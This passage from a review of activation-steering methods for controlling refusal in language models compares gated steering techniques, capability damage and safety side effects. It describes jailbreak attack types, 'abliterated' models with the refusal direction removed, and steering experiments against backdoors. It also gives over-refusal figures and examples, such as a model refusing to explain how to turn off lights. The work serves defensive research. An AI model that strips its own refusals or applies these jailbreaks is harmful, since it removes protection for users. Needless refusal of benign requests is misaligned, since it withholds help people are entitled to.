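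Any two directions would look alike at strengths where the model refuses nearly everything. Joad and colleagues say they chose strengths that kept refusals of harmless prompts below a limit, but with refusal rates this high, the limit can't have restricted their choice much. Their tests at weaker strengths are better evidence. In those tests, refusals of harmful and harmless prompts also rose together, although somewhat more gradually for the directions unrelated to safety.

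Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026), in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, tested how many directions are needed to control refusal. They steered with up to five at once:

h′ = h + a₁v₁ + … + aₖvₖ

where k is the number of directions and each a is a separate strength. An answer counted as a success only if it showed the intended behaviour and was coherent. For refusals that come from safety training, one direction was enough on both Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B, and adding more helped little. For refusals in general contexts, such as when an instruction tells the model to decline everything, even five directions did not give reliable control.

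The second result may have more to do with how the vectors were made than with refusal itself. For safety refusals, Wang and colleagues compared activations at the end of harmful and harmless prompts, before the model answered. For general refusals, they compared activations at the end of finished answers, after the model had refused or complied. A vector taken from the end of an answer might control the start of one poorly, even if the underlying behaviour is simple.

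For safety refusals, "a single direction" is best understood to mean that one direction is enough to control refusal, even though others also work. *Minionese* cites Wollschläger and colleagues (2025), who found cones of directions in which every direction controls refusal. The choice among these directions matters fairly little if the aim is only to get more refusals.

### Why uniform steering refuses too much

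A simplified picture shows why the two kinds of refusal rise together. Suppose a model refuses whenever an activation's position ρ along the refusal direction is above a threshold t. Uniform steering adds the same amount to every position, so the model now refuses when

ρ + α‖v‖ > t, which is the same as ρ > t − α‖v‖

Uniform steering therefore only lowers the threshold and can't change the order of the requests. If t = 2, the model answers both a disguised harmful request at 1.2 and a harmless question with alarming wording at 1.5. A push of 1 moves them to 2.2 and 2.5, and the model refuses both. No uniform push can make the model refuse the harmful request and still answer the harmless one.

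Sheng, Shen and colleagues (2025) measured this trade-off on Llama-3.1-8B in *AlphaSteer*. Adding their refusal vector to every input raised the share of jailbreak attempts that failed from 48% to 100%. But the model then answered only 4.0% of a set of harmless questions, down from 92.4%, and its accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 81% to 65%. Gemma-2-9B's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 79% to zero.

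Subtracting the component associated with false refusals from the vector helps only partly. A method called Surgical does this, then adds what remains to every input. In the same tests, Llama with Surgical stopped 83% of jailbreaks and answered 62% of the harmless questions. Gemma with Surgical answered slightly more harmless questions than the unsteered model but stopped only 42% of jailbreaks.

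### Measuring both errors

A test of refusal steering needs at least three sets of prompts. Openly harmful requests, from sets such as AdvBench and SORRY-Bench, show how often the model refuses when it should. Modern chat models already refuse most of these, so jailbreak prompts are a more demanding test, scored by the attack success rate. Sheng and colleagues disguised 100 AdvBench questions with seven kinds of attack, one of which presents a harmful request as a coding task, such as improving the code of a fraudulent online shop. They report the defence success rate, which is 100% minus the attack success rate.

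XSTest measures over-refusal with 250 safe prompts that resemble harmful ones, and also includes 200 unsafe prompts. OKTest has 300 safe questions that contain harmful-sounding words. *SCANS* (Cao, Yang and Zhao) quotes a Llama 2 response that refuses to explain how to kill the lights in a room, on the grounds that it could not help harm any living thing, including lights. Ordinary harmless instructions, such as those in Alpaca, are a much weaker test of over-refusal because few of them resemble harmful requests.

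Some researchers count refusals by searching for phrases such as "I'm sorry". This misses refusals that are worded unusually and wrongly counts answers that apologise and then comply. Arditi and colleagues therefore also used a safety classifier, Llama Guard 2, to judge whether each answer was harmful. But a classifier can label gibberish as safe because it contains nothing harmful. A steered model can therefore achieve a very low attack success rate by producing gibberish, so the coherence check in Wang and colleagues' success score is worth copying.

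### Switching steering on and off

Cao and colleagues aimed mainly at over-refusal. Their method, SCANS, tests each request and then pushes the model either towards refusing or towards answering:

h′ = h + σαv, where σ = −1 if s < T and σ = +1 otherwise

SCANS computes the refusal vector v as the difference between the mean activations for 64 harmful and 64 harmless questions, and applies it in the middle layers. To compute the score s, SCANS appends a positive opening such as "Sure" to the request and measures how the activation changes from the end of the request to the end of the opening. The score is the cosine similarity between this change and the average change for known harmful requests. The opening helps because when the model is about to wrongly refuse a harmless request, the activation at the end of that request resembles that of a harmful one.

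On Llama-2-7B, SCANS cut refusals of safe XSTest prompts from 58.0% to 9.2% and refusals on OKTest from 53.7% to 0.3%. It also cut refusals of *unsafe* XSTest prompts from 100% to 93.5%. Accuracy on MMLU, a test of general ability, fell from 47.2% to 40.5% on the 7B model but only from 53.6% to 53.0% on the 13B model.

These results depend heavily on the threshold T. At 0.75, used in the main experiment, the 7B model refused 9.2% of safe XSTest prompts. Lowering T to 0.70 increased this to 33.2%, and raising T to 0.80 cut refusals of unsafe prompts to 71.0%. Cao and colleagues justify their choice of 0.75 with this comparison, which uses the same benchmarks as their main results, so SCANS may do worse on requests from other sources.

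SCANS steers the model on every request. If it misclassifies a harmful request as harmless, it steers the model towards answering, which can make the model less safe than it was without steering.

Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, avoid this by steering in only one direction. Their method, CAST, uses the refusal vector v together with a condition vector c, which represents a type of request. To build c for harmfulness, they generated 4,050 harmful prompts in 45 categories, paired them with Alpaca instructions, and took the first principal component of the activations. CAST compares the prompt's activation with its projection onto c:

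s = cos(h, projection of h onto c) = |h·c| / (‖h‖‖c‖)

h′ = h + αv if s > θ, otherwise h′ = h

CAST makes this check once, while the model reads the prompt. If the condition holds, it steers every token of the answer.

CAST can steer when s, the similarity between an activation and the condition vector c, is above a threshold θ or when it is below θ, though descriptions usually mention only the first case. A grid search selects the direction of the comparison, along with θ and the layer. On Hermes 2 Pro, a fine-tuned version of Llama 3, the search selected steering when s was below 0.048. The score also ignores the sign of h·c, so activations pointing along c and directly away from it get the same score. Calling c a "harmfulness direction" is therefore a little misleading.

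CAST kept most of the extra refusals of harmful prompts and almost none of the extra refusals of harmless ones:

| Refusals of harmful / harmless prompts | No steering | Uniform | CAST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5 1.8B | 45.8% / 0.0% | 100.0% / 96.4% | 90.7% / 2.2% |
| Hermes 2 Pro | 19.3% / 1.0% | 98.0% / 91.8% | 83.3% / 2.4% |
| Zephyr Beta | 35.8% / 0.2% | 99.3% / 94.8% | 88.2% / 6.8% |
| Qwen 1.5 32B | 80.7% / 3.0% | 84.4% / 80.6% | 86.7% / 3.2% |

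The harmless test prompts came from Alpaca, like the harmless prompts used to build c. The gate therefore had to distinguish Alpaca instructions from SORRY-Bench questions, which is easier than distinguishing harmless requests from harmful ones. This mattered in Sheng and colleagues' tests, where all three models scored zero on both mathematics benchmarks with CAST, apparently because the gate classified the problems as harmful requests. Llama still answered 90.0% of the safe XSTest prompts, so a test of over-refusal alone would not have revealed the problem.

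*Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (2025), which used CAST to reduce toxic text, reports the opposite failure on Gemma 2 2B, where the gate often didn't fire at all. CAST lowered MMLU accuracy on Qwen 2.5 1.5B but worked much better on the 7B version. People proposing rival methods ran both these tests and Sheng and colleagues', and they had less reason to tune CAST well. Still, CAST is evidently hard to tune. Lee and colleagues found that useful thresholds lay between 0 and 0.1 for Hermes but 0.4 and 0.6 for Zephyr.

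CAST lets an operator combine conditions. One rule might refuse requests for legal opinions or hate speech, while another reverses the comparison to refuse everything except health questions. The exception rule also refuses questions on topics absent from the training prompts, because the gate only has to detect the permitted topic. It works better when that topic is very different from the others.

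SafeSwitch also turns refusal steering on only when needed. Kwon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *ALTSTEER*, describe it as monitoring the model's internal states with a safety prober, a classifier that looks for unsafe behaviour. In outline:

apply refusal control if the prober signals danger, otherwise leave the model alone

In tests on Llama-3.1-8B, SafeSwitch raised refusals on BeaverTails, a set of harmful requests, from 74.9% to 88.8%. It barely changed accuracy on mathematics, but compliance with safe XSTest prompts fell from 93.6% to 78.8%. This drop is nearly the reverse of CAST's failure, and checking for side effects only on mathematics would not have revealed it.

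### Letting the input set the strength

A gate can also be gradual, so that a doubtful case gets a smaller push. *AdaSteer* (2025) uses two vectors, one for rejecting and one that moves harmless requests towards compliance:

h′ = h + λᵣvᵣ + λ꜀v꜀

Logistic regression sets the two strengths, λᵣ and λ꜀, from the input's activations. A jailbreak should get a large λᵣ and a small λ꜀, and a harmless request should get a larger λ꜀. Fitting the regression requires ordinary harmful prompts and a small development set of jailbreaks, separate from the test prompts. *AdaSteer* reports better defence than earlier methods against seven attacks on Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen2.5-7B, with little effect on harmless requests.

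Kwon and colleagues reproduced the small side effects only on Llama. On Qwen2.5-7B, AdaSteer lowered accuracy on GSM8K from 82.9% to 7.4% and refusals on JailbreakBench, a set of harmful requests, from 95% to 71%. A gradual rule evidently doesn't prevent large errors on inputs unlike those it was fitted to.

Sheng and colleagues' AlphaSteer replaces the fixed vector with a matrix that computes a different vector for each activation:

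h′ = h + λΔPh

The matrix P removes everything an activation has in common with harmless activations. Ideally, Ph = 0 for every harmless prompt, so steering at any strength leaves its activation h unchanged. Sheng and colleagues then fit Δ by least squares so that ΔPh is close to the refusal vector r for harmful prompts.

Suppose each activation has two numbers and all harmless ones have the form (a, 0). Then P turns (a, b) into (0, b). If harmful activations look like (1, 2), Δ can turn (0, 2) into r. Steering then adds nothing to any harmless prompt's activation, r to a typical harmful prompt's, and half of r to one at (1, 1).

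The example also shows where the method could fail. A harmful prompt with an activation of (1, 0) gets no push, and one at (1, −2) gets −r, which pushes the model away from refusing. A harmless prompt of an unfamiliar kind may have a large second number and get pushed, because P protects only prompts that resemble the harmless ones used to build it. If those prompts are many and varied, their activations may spread at least slightly in every direction, leaving no direction for P to keep. In practice, Sheng and colleagues treat the directions with the least spread as if they had none, so the protection is approximate.

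AlphaSteer nevertheless did very well in their tests. These are the defence success rate averaged over seven attacks, compliance with safe XSTest prompts, and accuracy on GSM8K:

| No steering → AlphaSteer | Jailbreaks stopped | XSTest compliance | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.0% → 91.9% | 92.4% → 91.2% | 81% → 84% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20.6% → 97.3% | 97.2% → 95.6% | 96% → 95% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 24.7% → 98.2% | 82.0% → 79.2% | 79% → 79% |

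No other method in the comparison came close to this combination. AlphaSteer's weakest result was against Cipher, one of the seven attacks. On Llama, it stopped 63% of these attempts, while adding the same refusal vector to every prompt stopped all of them. The vector was strong enough, so the learned map must have failed to detect many of the attacks. Sheng and colleagues did not test larger models or models trained to reason at length.

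### Keeping the push one-sided

In *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety*, D'Incà, Sebe and Mancini (2026) studied models that accept images and video as well as text. They tested whether a refusal direction from text alone would work, because unsafe images are harder to collect than unsafe text. It did, but without a gate it also caused false refusals. At one layer of Gemma 3 4B, the steered model refused 96.4% of safe images.

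They found that image activations share a component that points along the refusal direction, whatever the image shows. Their method, MARS, estimates this component as the average activation m on randomly coloured images and subtracts it. It then keeps only positive positions along the refusal direction u, which has length 1:

s = ReLU((h − m)·u) u

h′ = h + (r / ‖s‖) s

The function ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero, so an input on the harmless side gets no push. This avoids the reversed push that a purely linear map can produce. The number r is the distance from the recentred activation to the nearer of two averages, one for accepted prompts and one for refused ones. It limits the push to a region that the text examples cover. (A tiny constant, left out here, prevents division by zero.)

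Dividing s by its own length cancels its size, so the push is r·u whenever the position is positive. With r = 4, inputs at 0.01 and 3 both move by 4, while an input at −0.01 doesn't move. The ReLU thus works as an on/off switch, and an input just past zero gets as much steering as an obviously harmful one at the same r.

MARS steers only the prompt and the first generated token, because the opening of an answer largely determines the rest. D'Incà and colleagues tested it on five models, and on Qwen3-VL it raised refusals of video jailbreaks by 59.4 points. They counted refusals by matching standard phrases, so this figure doesn't show whether the remaining answers were harmful.

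### Refusing and then helping

A bare refusal is safe but not very useful to someone who has a legitimate need behind a badly chosen request. Kwon and colleagues designed ALTSTEER to make a model refuse and then suggest a safe alternative. It uses a refusal vector and an alternative vector, with strengths that change as the answer gets longer:

h′ = h + λᵣ(i)vᵣ + λₐ(i)vₐ

λᵣ(i) = λᵣ(0)·(1 − √(i/T))

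λₐ(i) = λₐ(0)·(1 + √(i/T))

Here i is the token's position and T is the maximum length, 512 tokens. On Llama-3.1-8B, the strengths start at 1.5 for refusal and 1.0 for the alternative. By token 128, the refusal strength has halved to 0.75 and the alternative's has risen to 1.5.

Kwon and colleagues compute the refusal vector as the difference between the model's activations on harmful prompts it refuses and on harmful prompts it answers. Because both sets are harmful, this contrast isolates refusal better than a comparison of harmful with harmless prompts. For the alternative vector, they take refusals that explain themselves and suggest something safer, and subtract the activations for one-sentence refusals of the same requests. They then remove the alternative vector's component along the refusal vector.

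ALTSTEER steers only if the cosine similarity between the prompt's final activation and the refusal vector, averaged over all layers, is above zero. This tests whether the model is already inclined to refuse. A successful jailbreak removes that inclination, so ALTSTEER will tend not to steer when steering is most needed. On Llama, the test recognised 76.5% of harmful prompts, and refusals on AdvBench fell from 93.5% to 92.3%. ALTSTEER is therefore better seen as a way of improving refusals than as a defence.

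On Llama, it did raise the share of responses to harmful requests that offered a *safe* alternative, from 22.4% to 61.1%. On Qwen2.5-7B, which usually offers one anyway, the share fell from 84.3% to 83.1%.

The improvement on Llama also came with more unsafe responses. Among responses with an alternative, the unsafe share rose from 8.6% to 18.0%. Since alternatives also became three times as common, the share of *all* responses with an unsafe alternative rose from about 2% to 13%. That increase seems too large to justify friendlier refusals in most deployments.

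### Limiting drift along the assistant axis

Anthropic's work on the "assistant axis" (January 2026) doesn't require a decision about whether a request is harmful. The axis is a direction along which activations differ between a model's usual assistant character and other characters it can play. Some jailbreaks work by drawing the model into another character. The method leaves activations alone while they stay in their normal range and moves them back to its edge when they drift out. If ρ is the position along the axis u and τ is the lower limit:

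if ρ < τ, h′ = h + (τ − ρ)u; otherwise h′ = h

With τ = 2, an activation at 1.9 moves by 0.1 and one at −1 moves by 3. Setting the limit slightly wrong therefore causes only a small unnecessary push, whereas CAST and MARS apply the full push as soon as the threshold is crossed. The drawback of this design is that a harmful request triggers no correction if it leaves the model in its assistant character.

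### What the gates need and how they fail

These methods differ in what their designers must know beforehand and in what happens to a request that they misjudge:

| Method | What it needs in advance | Harmful request missed | Harmless request caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCANS | 64 harmful and 64 harmless questions, a threshold | Pushed towards answering | Pushed towards refusing |
| CAST | Thousands of prompts by category, a search for layer and threshold | Left unsteered | Full push on every token |
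| SafeSwitch | A classifier of internal states | Left unsteered | Refusal control applied |
| AdaSteer | Harmful prompts, a few jailbreaks | Weak refusal push, possibly a push to comply | Stronger refusal push |
| AlphaSteer | Varied harmless prompts, harmful prompts | Little push, possibly reversed | Push grows with unfamiliarity |
| MARS | Harmful and harmless text, coloured images | Left unsteered | Full push at the first token |
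| ALTSTEER | Harmful prompts refused and answered, two styles of refusal | Left unsteered | Refusal push that fades |
| Assistant axis | Examples of characters, a normal range | Left unsteered | Moved only to the limit |

The safest of these errors is to miss a harmful request and leave the model unsteered, because its training may still make it refuse. SCANS, AdaSteer and AlphaSteer can all weaken this trained tendency to refuse.

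Kwon and colleagues ran four of the methods on the same tests, which gives a fairer comparison than figures from separate papers, although one of the four is their own:

| Llama-3.1-8B / Qwen2.5-7B | AdvBench refusals | XSTest compliance | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 93.5% / 99.2% | 93.6% / 96.8% | 74.6% / 82.9% |
| CAST | 97.9% / 99.6% | 87.6% / 93.2% | 0.4% / 1.1% |
| AdaSteer | 96.2% / 90.8% | 94.4% / 90.4% | 71.8% / 7.4% |
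| SafeSwitch | 99.6% / 98.1% | 78.8% / 74.4% | 73.8% / 82.1% |
| ALTSTEER | 92.3% / 99.2% | 93.6% / 95.2% | 74.3% / 83.2% |

In this comparison, a second group also found that CAST fails on mathematics. The unsteered models already refused nearly all of the AdvBench requests, so steering could add at most a few points there while risking much larger losses elsewhere. The comparison leaves out AlphaSteer, which had the best results against jailbreaks in Sheng and colleagues' own tests. An independent test of AlphaSteer on harmless prompts unlike those used to construct P would be especially useful.

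Even an accurate gate will mostly fire on harmless requests if harmful ones are rare. On Llama, 95.9% of the prompts that triggered ALTSTEER's gate were harmful. Judging from the reported precision, recall and accuracy, about 39% of the test prompts were harmful, and the gate fired on about 2% of the harmless ones. If only 1% of real requests were harmful, the same gate would fire on about 77 harmful and 209 harmless requests out of every 10,000, so nearly three quarters of its interventions would be mistakes. A developer should therefore judge a gate by the share of harmless requests that trigger it, measured on the kinds of requests the model will receive.

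## Measuring the damage to general capability

When a gate triggers steering on a harmless request, the model may still answer, but less well. Uniform steering creates that risk for every request. A gain in honesty or refusal therefore means little until the experimenter has measured how the same vector, at the same strength, affects performance on unrelated tasks.

### Why unrelated work suffers

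Uniform steering applies the same push towards honesty at every token, including those that don't need it, such as the digits in a sum. Steering the prompt adds to the problem, because the model then works from an altered version of the question. Anthropic steered both the user's question and the model's reply in its 2024 feature-steering study, and lists this as a limitation.

A push can also take activations outside the range that the later layers learned to process. How much harm this does depends on direction as well as distance. According to *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (2026), a few directions in activation space are catastrophic for the model, and typically 1–5% of a contrastive vector's squared length lies along them. In a simplified picture,

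damage ≈ ½α² Σ cᵢvᵢ²

where vᵢ is the vector's component along direction i and cᵢ is how sensitive the model is to that direction. Suppose v has length 1, with 4% of its squared length along a direction of sensitivity 100 and the rest along directions of sensitivity 1. The sum is 4 + 0.96, so the 4% causes about four fifths of the damage. Removing it shortens the vector by only 2%. The paper proposes this kind of removal and reports that it makes fragile vectors robust without retraining.

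The formula also suggests why moderate steering can be fairly safe. Doubling α quadruples the damage, but when α is small it only roughly doubles the intended effect.

Damage builds up over a long answer because each token the steered model writes becomes input for the next. Suppose steering adds a 0.1% chance of a fatal error at every token. If these errors are independent, 99.9% of one-token answers will contain no such error, compared with 90% of 100-token answers and 37% of 1,000-token answers. Models correct some of their own mistakes, so the real decline may be slower. Repetition speeds it up, since a phrase that has already appeared twice is more likely to appear again.

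### The checks, from cheapest to most expensive

KL divergence and cross-entropy on ordinary text are the cheapest checks, because the model doesn't have to write anything. Cross-entropy measures how badly the model predicts a text:

cross-entropy = −(1/n) Σ log q(xᵢ)

Here n is the number of tokens and q(xᵢ) is the probability the steered model assigns to the i-th token given the ones before it. A rise over the unsteered model's value indicates damage. But rare errors have little effect on an average. If steering cuts the probability of one crucial digit in a 200-token solution from 0.99 to 0.01, cross-entropy rises by only about 0.023. Both measures also use a fixed text, so the steered model never continues from its own mistakes.

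Herbster and colleagues reversed the check by computing the cross-entropy of the steered model's answers under the unsteered model, which was prompted to be honest or kind. This examines what the steered model writes, but the score improves both when the text is more natural and when it is closer to the wanted behaviour. Repetitive text can also score well.

Experimenters often score multiple-choice tests such as MMLU by comparing the probabilities of the four answer letters, so even a model that can no longer write a sentence produces a valid answer. A steady score also doesn't rule out other changes. In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026), accuracy on MMLU and TriviaQA typically changed by less than 5%, although the largest changes listed include 8.5 and 12.3 points. Jailbreaks still succeeded more often on the steered models.

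Measuring repetition requires written answers but no judge. Herbster and colleagues, for example, count reused sentences and word sequences. Such counts rise as a conversation gets longer, so they need to be compared with counts from an unsteered conversation of the same length. They don't detect fluent nonsense that doesn't repeat.

To produce a coherence score, a language model judges each answer, usually for fluency, structure and grammar. Herbster and colleagues chose settings that kept at least 90% of the coherence of the unsteered, well-prompted model. With some of the honesty settings they chose, the steered model still lost about nine in ten AlpacaEval comparisons, so a coherence threshold is not enough to rule out damage to general capability.

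Tests in which a judge scores open-ended answers cost the most and come closest to ordinary use. Besides AlpacaEval, experimenters use MT-Bench, which scores answers to two-turn questions. Both can detect answers that are fluent but unhelpful, but the judge can miss factual errors and tends to favour longer answers.

### More refusals, lower scores

O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, measured both the benefits and the harms of steering Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model. They trained a sparse autoencoder with 24,576 features on the activations after the sixth layer. Then they had the model refuse to write a manual for making a Molotov cocktail. Fewer than 100 features were active on at least two tokens of the refusal. Of these features, 22373 increased refusals most consistently in tests on 250 other prompts.

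To steer, they held this feature at a fixed value c on every token:

h′ = h + (c − f)d

where f is the feature's normal activity and d is its direction. Only 32 features are active on any token, so f is usually zero and the method is close to uniform steering.

| Phi-3 Mini | No steering | c = 10 | c = 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful WildGuard prompts refused | 58.3% | 90.7% | 96.0% |
| Crescendo jailbreaks that succeeded | 55.9% | 42.7% | 32.6% |
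| Harmless WildGuard prompts refused | 6.0% | 40.6% | 68.4% |
| MMLU | 68.8% | 58.6% | 36.0% |
| TruthfulQA | 65.0% | 60.1% | 53.8% |
| GSM8K | 82.5% | 70.0% | 35.6% |

WildGuard includes prompts that disguise a harmful request, and Crescendo builds up to one over several turns. Steering made the model more robust to both, but at c = 12 its MMLU score was not far above the 25% expected from guessing.

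O'Brien and colleagues found no refusals in the benchmark answers, so over-refusal doesn't explain the lower scores. MMLU scores fell in every category, including mathematics. The steered model picked option C much more often than any other, so a bias towards that letter may explain some of the MMLU loss. It can't explain the drop on GSM8K, where the model writes out a solution and accuracy fell even further.

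A model can become more cautious without losing this much capability. A system prompt about safety changed none of the three benchmark scores by more than 2.2 points, although it raised refusals of harmful WildGuard prompts only to 69.5%. Amplifying features unrelated to safety can also do damage. When O'Brien and colleagues amplified a feature for Western philosophy, the scores in some settings fell more than they did with the refusal feature. One steered answer wrongly credited Alan Turing with creating the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles.

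The choice of layer may be partly to blame. They used the sixth because the autoencoder trained best there, but steering usually works best nearer the middle. A smaller test on Llama-3.1-8B did show the same trade-off, with refusals of harmful WildGuard prompts rising from 59.8% to 80.0% while MMLU fell from 68.0% to 59.1%. (The paper gives 60.65% both for Llama's steered GSM8K accuracy and for its refusals of safe XSTest prompts. The second figure looks like a copying error, since no whole number out of 250 prompts gives that percentage.)

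### A moderate range, with effects elsewhere

Anthropic's study, published a month earlier, found a range of steering strengths that caused little loss of capability. The team steered Claude 3 Sonnet with 29 features related to social bias and political ideology, at nine strengths from −20 to 20. Between −5 and 5, MMLU accuracy did not change significantly. Outside that range it fell sharply, as did accuracy on PubMedQA, a set of biomedical questions. To the team's surprise, the range was the same for all 29 features. The range is specific to that model and autoencoder, so a strength of 5 may be harmless elsewhere or may seriously reduce capability.

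The team estimated accuracy from ten sampled answers per question and attributed fluctuations around a strength of zero to this method. A small loss inside the safe range would therefore have been hard to detect. A safe range is also useful only if the wanted behaviour appears within it. For Phi-3 Mini, O'Brien and colleagues found that the text mostly began to change at values above 10, but a value of 10 had already lowered the MMLU score by ten points.

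Within the safe range, steering a feature also affected answers on other subjects. Anthropic took a feature that is active on discussions of gender bias and raised it from −5 to 5, which increased the gender bias score by 10% and the age bias score by 13%. A feature for anti-abortion views increased anti-immigration answers by 21.6%, while a feature for immigration changed them by only 3.9%. But setting a "multiple perspectives" feature to 5 lowered the age bias score by 17% and the disability bias score by 7%, without reducing accuracy on the bias benchmark.

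*Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) found widespread side effects among 67 behaviours on three models. These effects were often asymmetric. For example, steering towards behaviour A might increase B, while steering towards B reduced A. Similarity between the vectors explained at most 23% of the effects, so checking that an honesty vector is nearly perpendicular to another behaviour's vector is a poor substitute for measuring that behaviour. The paper also presents a method for ranking likely side effects in advance, which could help experimenters decide what to measure first.

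### Ghost Hunt

In *Ghost Hunt* (November 2026), Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried to switch off backdoors in 16 models with up to 8 billion parameters, and a comparison with random vectors was decisive. A backdoor is a behaviour that someone has trained into a model and that stays hidden until a particular trigger appears in the input.

They were concerned about "abliterated" models, from which someone has removed the refusal direction. More than 9,000 models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, have "abliterated" in their names, and individuals uploaded most of them. All these models have weights that differ from the originals, so a user can't tell from a difference alone whether the uploader also added a backdoor.

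Harabor and colleagues built a steering direction from six questions that Anthropic had used to detect backdoored models with linear probes. Steering along it worked no better than steering along random directions, and no single push switched off the backdoor across a whole model family without breaking the model. Without the random directions for comparison, they might have credited the probe whenever a backdoor stopped working, even though a large push in many other directions would have had the same effect. The result also shows that a direction can be good for detecting something without being good for controlling it.

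A direction built from the trigger worked better, but someone who suspects a backdoor usually doesn't know its trigger. They also warn that multiple-choice benchmarks can miss the damage steering does to written answers. This matters for any claim that steering left a model intact, because a one-letter answer is too short for errors to build up.

### Reasoning, coding and agent tasks

Few studies measure how steering affects long reasoning, coding or agent work, and most of these test vectors for something other than honesty or refusal. Many refusal studies report GSM8K scores, but GSM8K problems need only short solutions.

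*Get Hint-Augmented GRPO Done Right Through Activation Steering* (2026) tested a vector trained on mathematics using LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems. On four small models, the share of problems solved in at least one of eight attempts rose by 1.5 to 3.0 percentage points. However, the vector was meant to improve reasoning, and the models had been trained with the same method. Allowing eight attempts can also hide damage. If a model's chance of solving a problem fell from 50% to 30% per attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in eight attempts would fall only from 99.6% to 94.2%.

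Steering can greatly improve reasoning scores when the baseline is weak. *Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models* (2026) tested it on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Steering raised accuracy on GSM8K from 36.8%, when the model answered directly, to 74.8%, and the average answer grew from 66 to 651 tokens. The vector evidently made the model write out its working, but accuracy was no higher than the 77.4% the model scored with ordinary step-by-step reasoning and no steering.

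Few studies measure capability on agent tasks, but Lasnier, Froger and colleagues (2026) do so in *TrustMI*. They trained vectors that make a model more or less willing to rely on what a user tells it, then added them to every user turn and every tool output. To check whether changes in safety behaviour came from lost competence, they also ran two agent benchmarks without the harmful requests or malicious instructions, along with separate tests of knowledge, reasoning and tool use. They conclude that the changes in the agents' behaviour were not merely the result of degraded abilities. A lower score on benign agent tasks would be harder to interpret than a lower score on MMLU, because an agent that distrusts genuine information may fail a task without having lost any skill.

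*Tunable Tool-Call Rates in LLM Agents via Representation Steering* (2026) found that stronger steering made agents call tools more often, and that they still mostly chose suitable ones. But choosing the right tool is only one step of a task, and none of these four studies shows how much an honesty or refusal vector would impair an agent that works for hours.

### The random-vector control

A random vector of equal length shows whether an effect depends on the direction or would follow from any push of that size. To make one, draw a list g of random numbers from a normal distribution and rescale it:

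r = ‖v‖ · g/‖g‖

The control run applies a random vector r at the same layer, tokens and strength as the steering vector v. In a space of d dimensions, the cosine similarity between r and v is typically about 1/√d in size, or 0.016 for activations with 4,096 entries, so r reproduces almost none of v's effect by chance.

Steering vectors of equal length can disturb a model by different amounts. In the inference-time intervention experiments, random directions moved the model's predictions far less than the truthful direction did. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) therefore adds two controls to the random vector of equal length. One uses the same examples and procedure as the real vector but shuffles the labels, and the other matches the real vector's KL divergence on unrelated prompts. Over 109 settings, the real vectors shifted behaviour in the intended direction by 0.124 on average, while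 all three controls stayed near zero.

That study drew 20 random directions for each control. A useless vector would beat all 20 by luck about once in 21 tries, compared with half the time against a single random vector. Methods that rotate activations need a random plane as their control. In *Angular Steering* (2025), Qwen2.5-7B stayed controllable even when one of the plane's two directions was random, so replacing only one direction can be too weak a test.

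Steering with random vectors sometimes improves benchmark scores but often lowers them. *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (2026) reports modest gains from random directions on JailbreakBench and MMLU. When the strength varied with the context, steering along random directions towards one task lowered average accuracy over 11 tasks by 8 to 33 points. Experimenters should therefore give the random-vector control the same search over settings as the real vector, and run it on the capability tests as well as on the target behaviour.

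### A minimum test set

Anyone who reports a gain from steering should do at least the following:

1. Choose the layer, tokens and strength on separate data, then run every test at exactly that setting. Hewitt's vector, which steered for a different task at each of four strengths, is a warning against relying on results from a weaker push.
2. Measure KL divergence or cross-entropy on ordinary text, and report the worst passages as well as the average.
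3. Run MMLU or a similar test on at least 1,000 questions, and report how often the model picks each letter. At 70% accuracy, 1,000 questions give a standard error of about 1.4 points, so a smaller set can easily miss a loss of a few points.
4. Give the model problems that need a long written solution with a checkable answer, and score single attempts. Include coding or agent tasks if the model will do such work.
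5. Have a judge compare steered and unsteered answers to open instructions without knowing which is which. Measure repetition over several turns, and read a sample of the answers.
6. Repeat the target test and the capability tests with random vectors of equal length, preferably 20 of them. If computation is short, use fewer questions for the random vectors before dropping the control.

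## Checking whether steering weakened other safety behaviour

A steered model can keep its MMLU score and still lose part of its safety training. Capability tests don't detect this because they contain few or no harmful requests. In *The Rogue Scalpel*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025) steered Llama-3.1-8B with a sparse autoencoder feature for Portuguese. The model answered in Portuguese, as intended, but it also complied with a harmful request that it refused without steering.

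### Entanglement

Siu and colleagues call such side effects entanglement. Their benchmark, SteeringSafety, has 17 datasets in seven areas: harmful requests, bias, hallucination, social behaviours, reasoning, epistemic integrity (common misconceptions and subtle distortion of a user's opinion) and normative judgment (moral dilemmas and political views). They applied their five steering methods to Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B, one target at a time, and measured how far the scores on everything else moved:

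entanglement = √( (1/n) Σ (y′ᵢ − yᵢ)² )

Here n is the number of datasets outside the target area, and yᵢ and y′ᵢ are the scores on dataset i before and after steering. With n = 16, entanglement is 10 if one score drops by 40 points and the rest stay the same, but also if all 16 scores move by 10 points, whether up or down. Entanglement can therefore be low despite one serious failure, and a high value may include improvements, so the separate scores matter more than the combined value.

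Steering hardly changed reasoning, with entanglement below 2% in every case. It most affected normative judgment and social behaviours, such as flattering the user, favouring a brand, claiming human traits and trying to prolong a conversation. The worst decline among the social behaviours was 76%, but average entanglement in the most affected area was only just over 10% on Llama and about 5% on the other two models. Testing only reasoning would miss these larger effects.

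Steering towards harmful compliance consistently made models flatter users more and try harder to keep them talking, but developers have no reason to steer that way. Steering against hallucination is a better guide to the side effects of steering for a good purpose. The table divides each method's effect on hallucination by its entanglement, so a value above 1 means that hallucination improved by more than the other scores typically moved.

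| Effect on hallucination ÷ entanglement | Gemma-2-2B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
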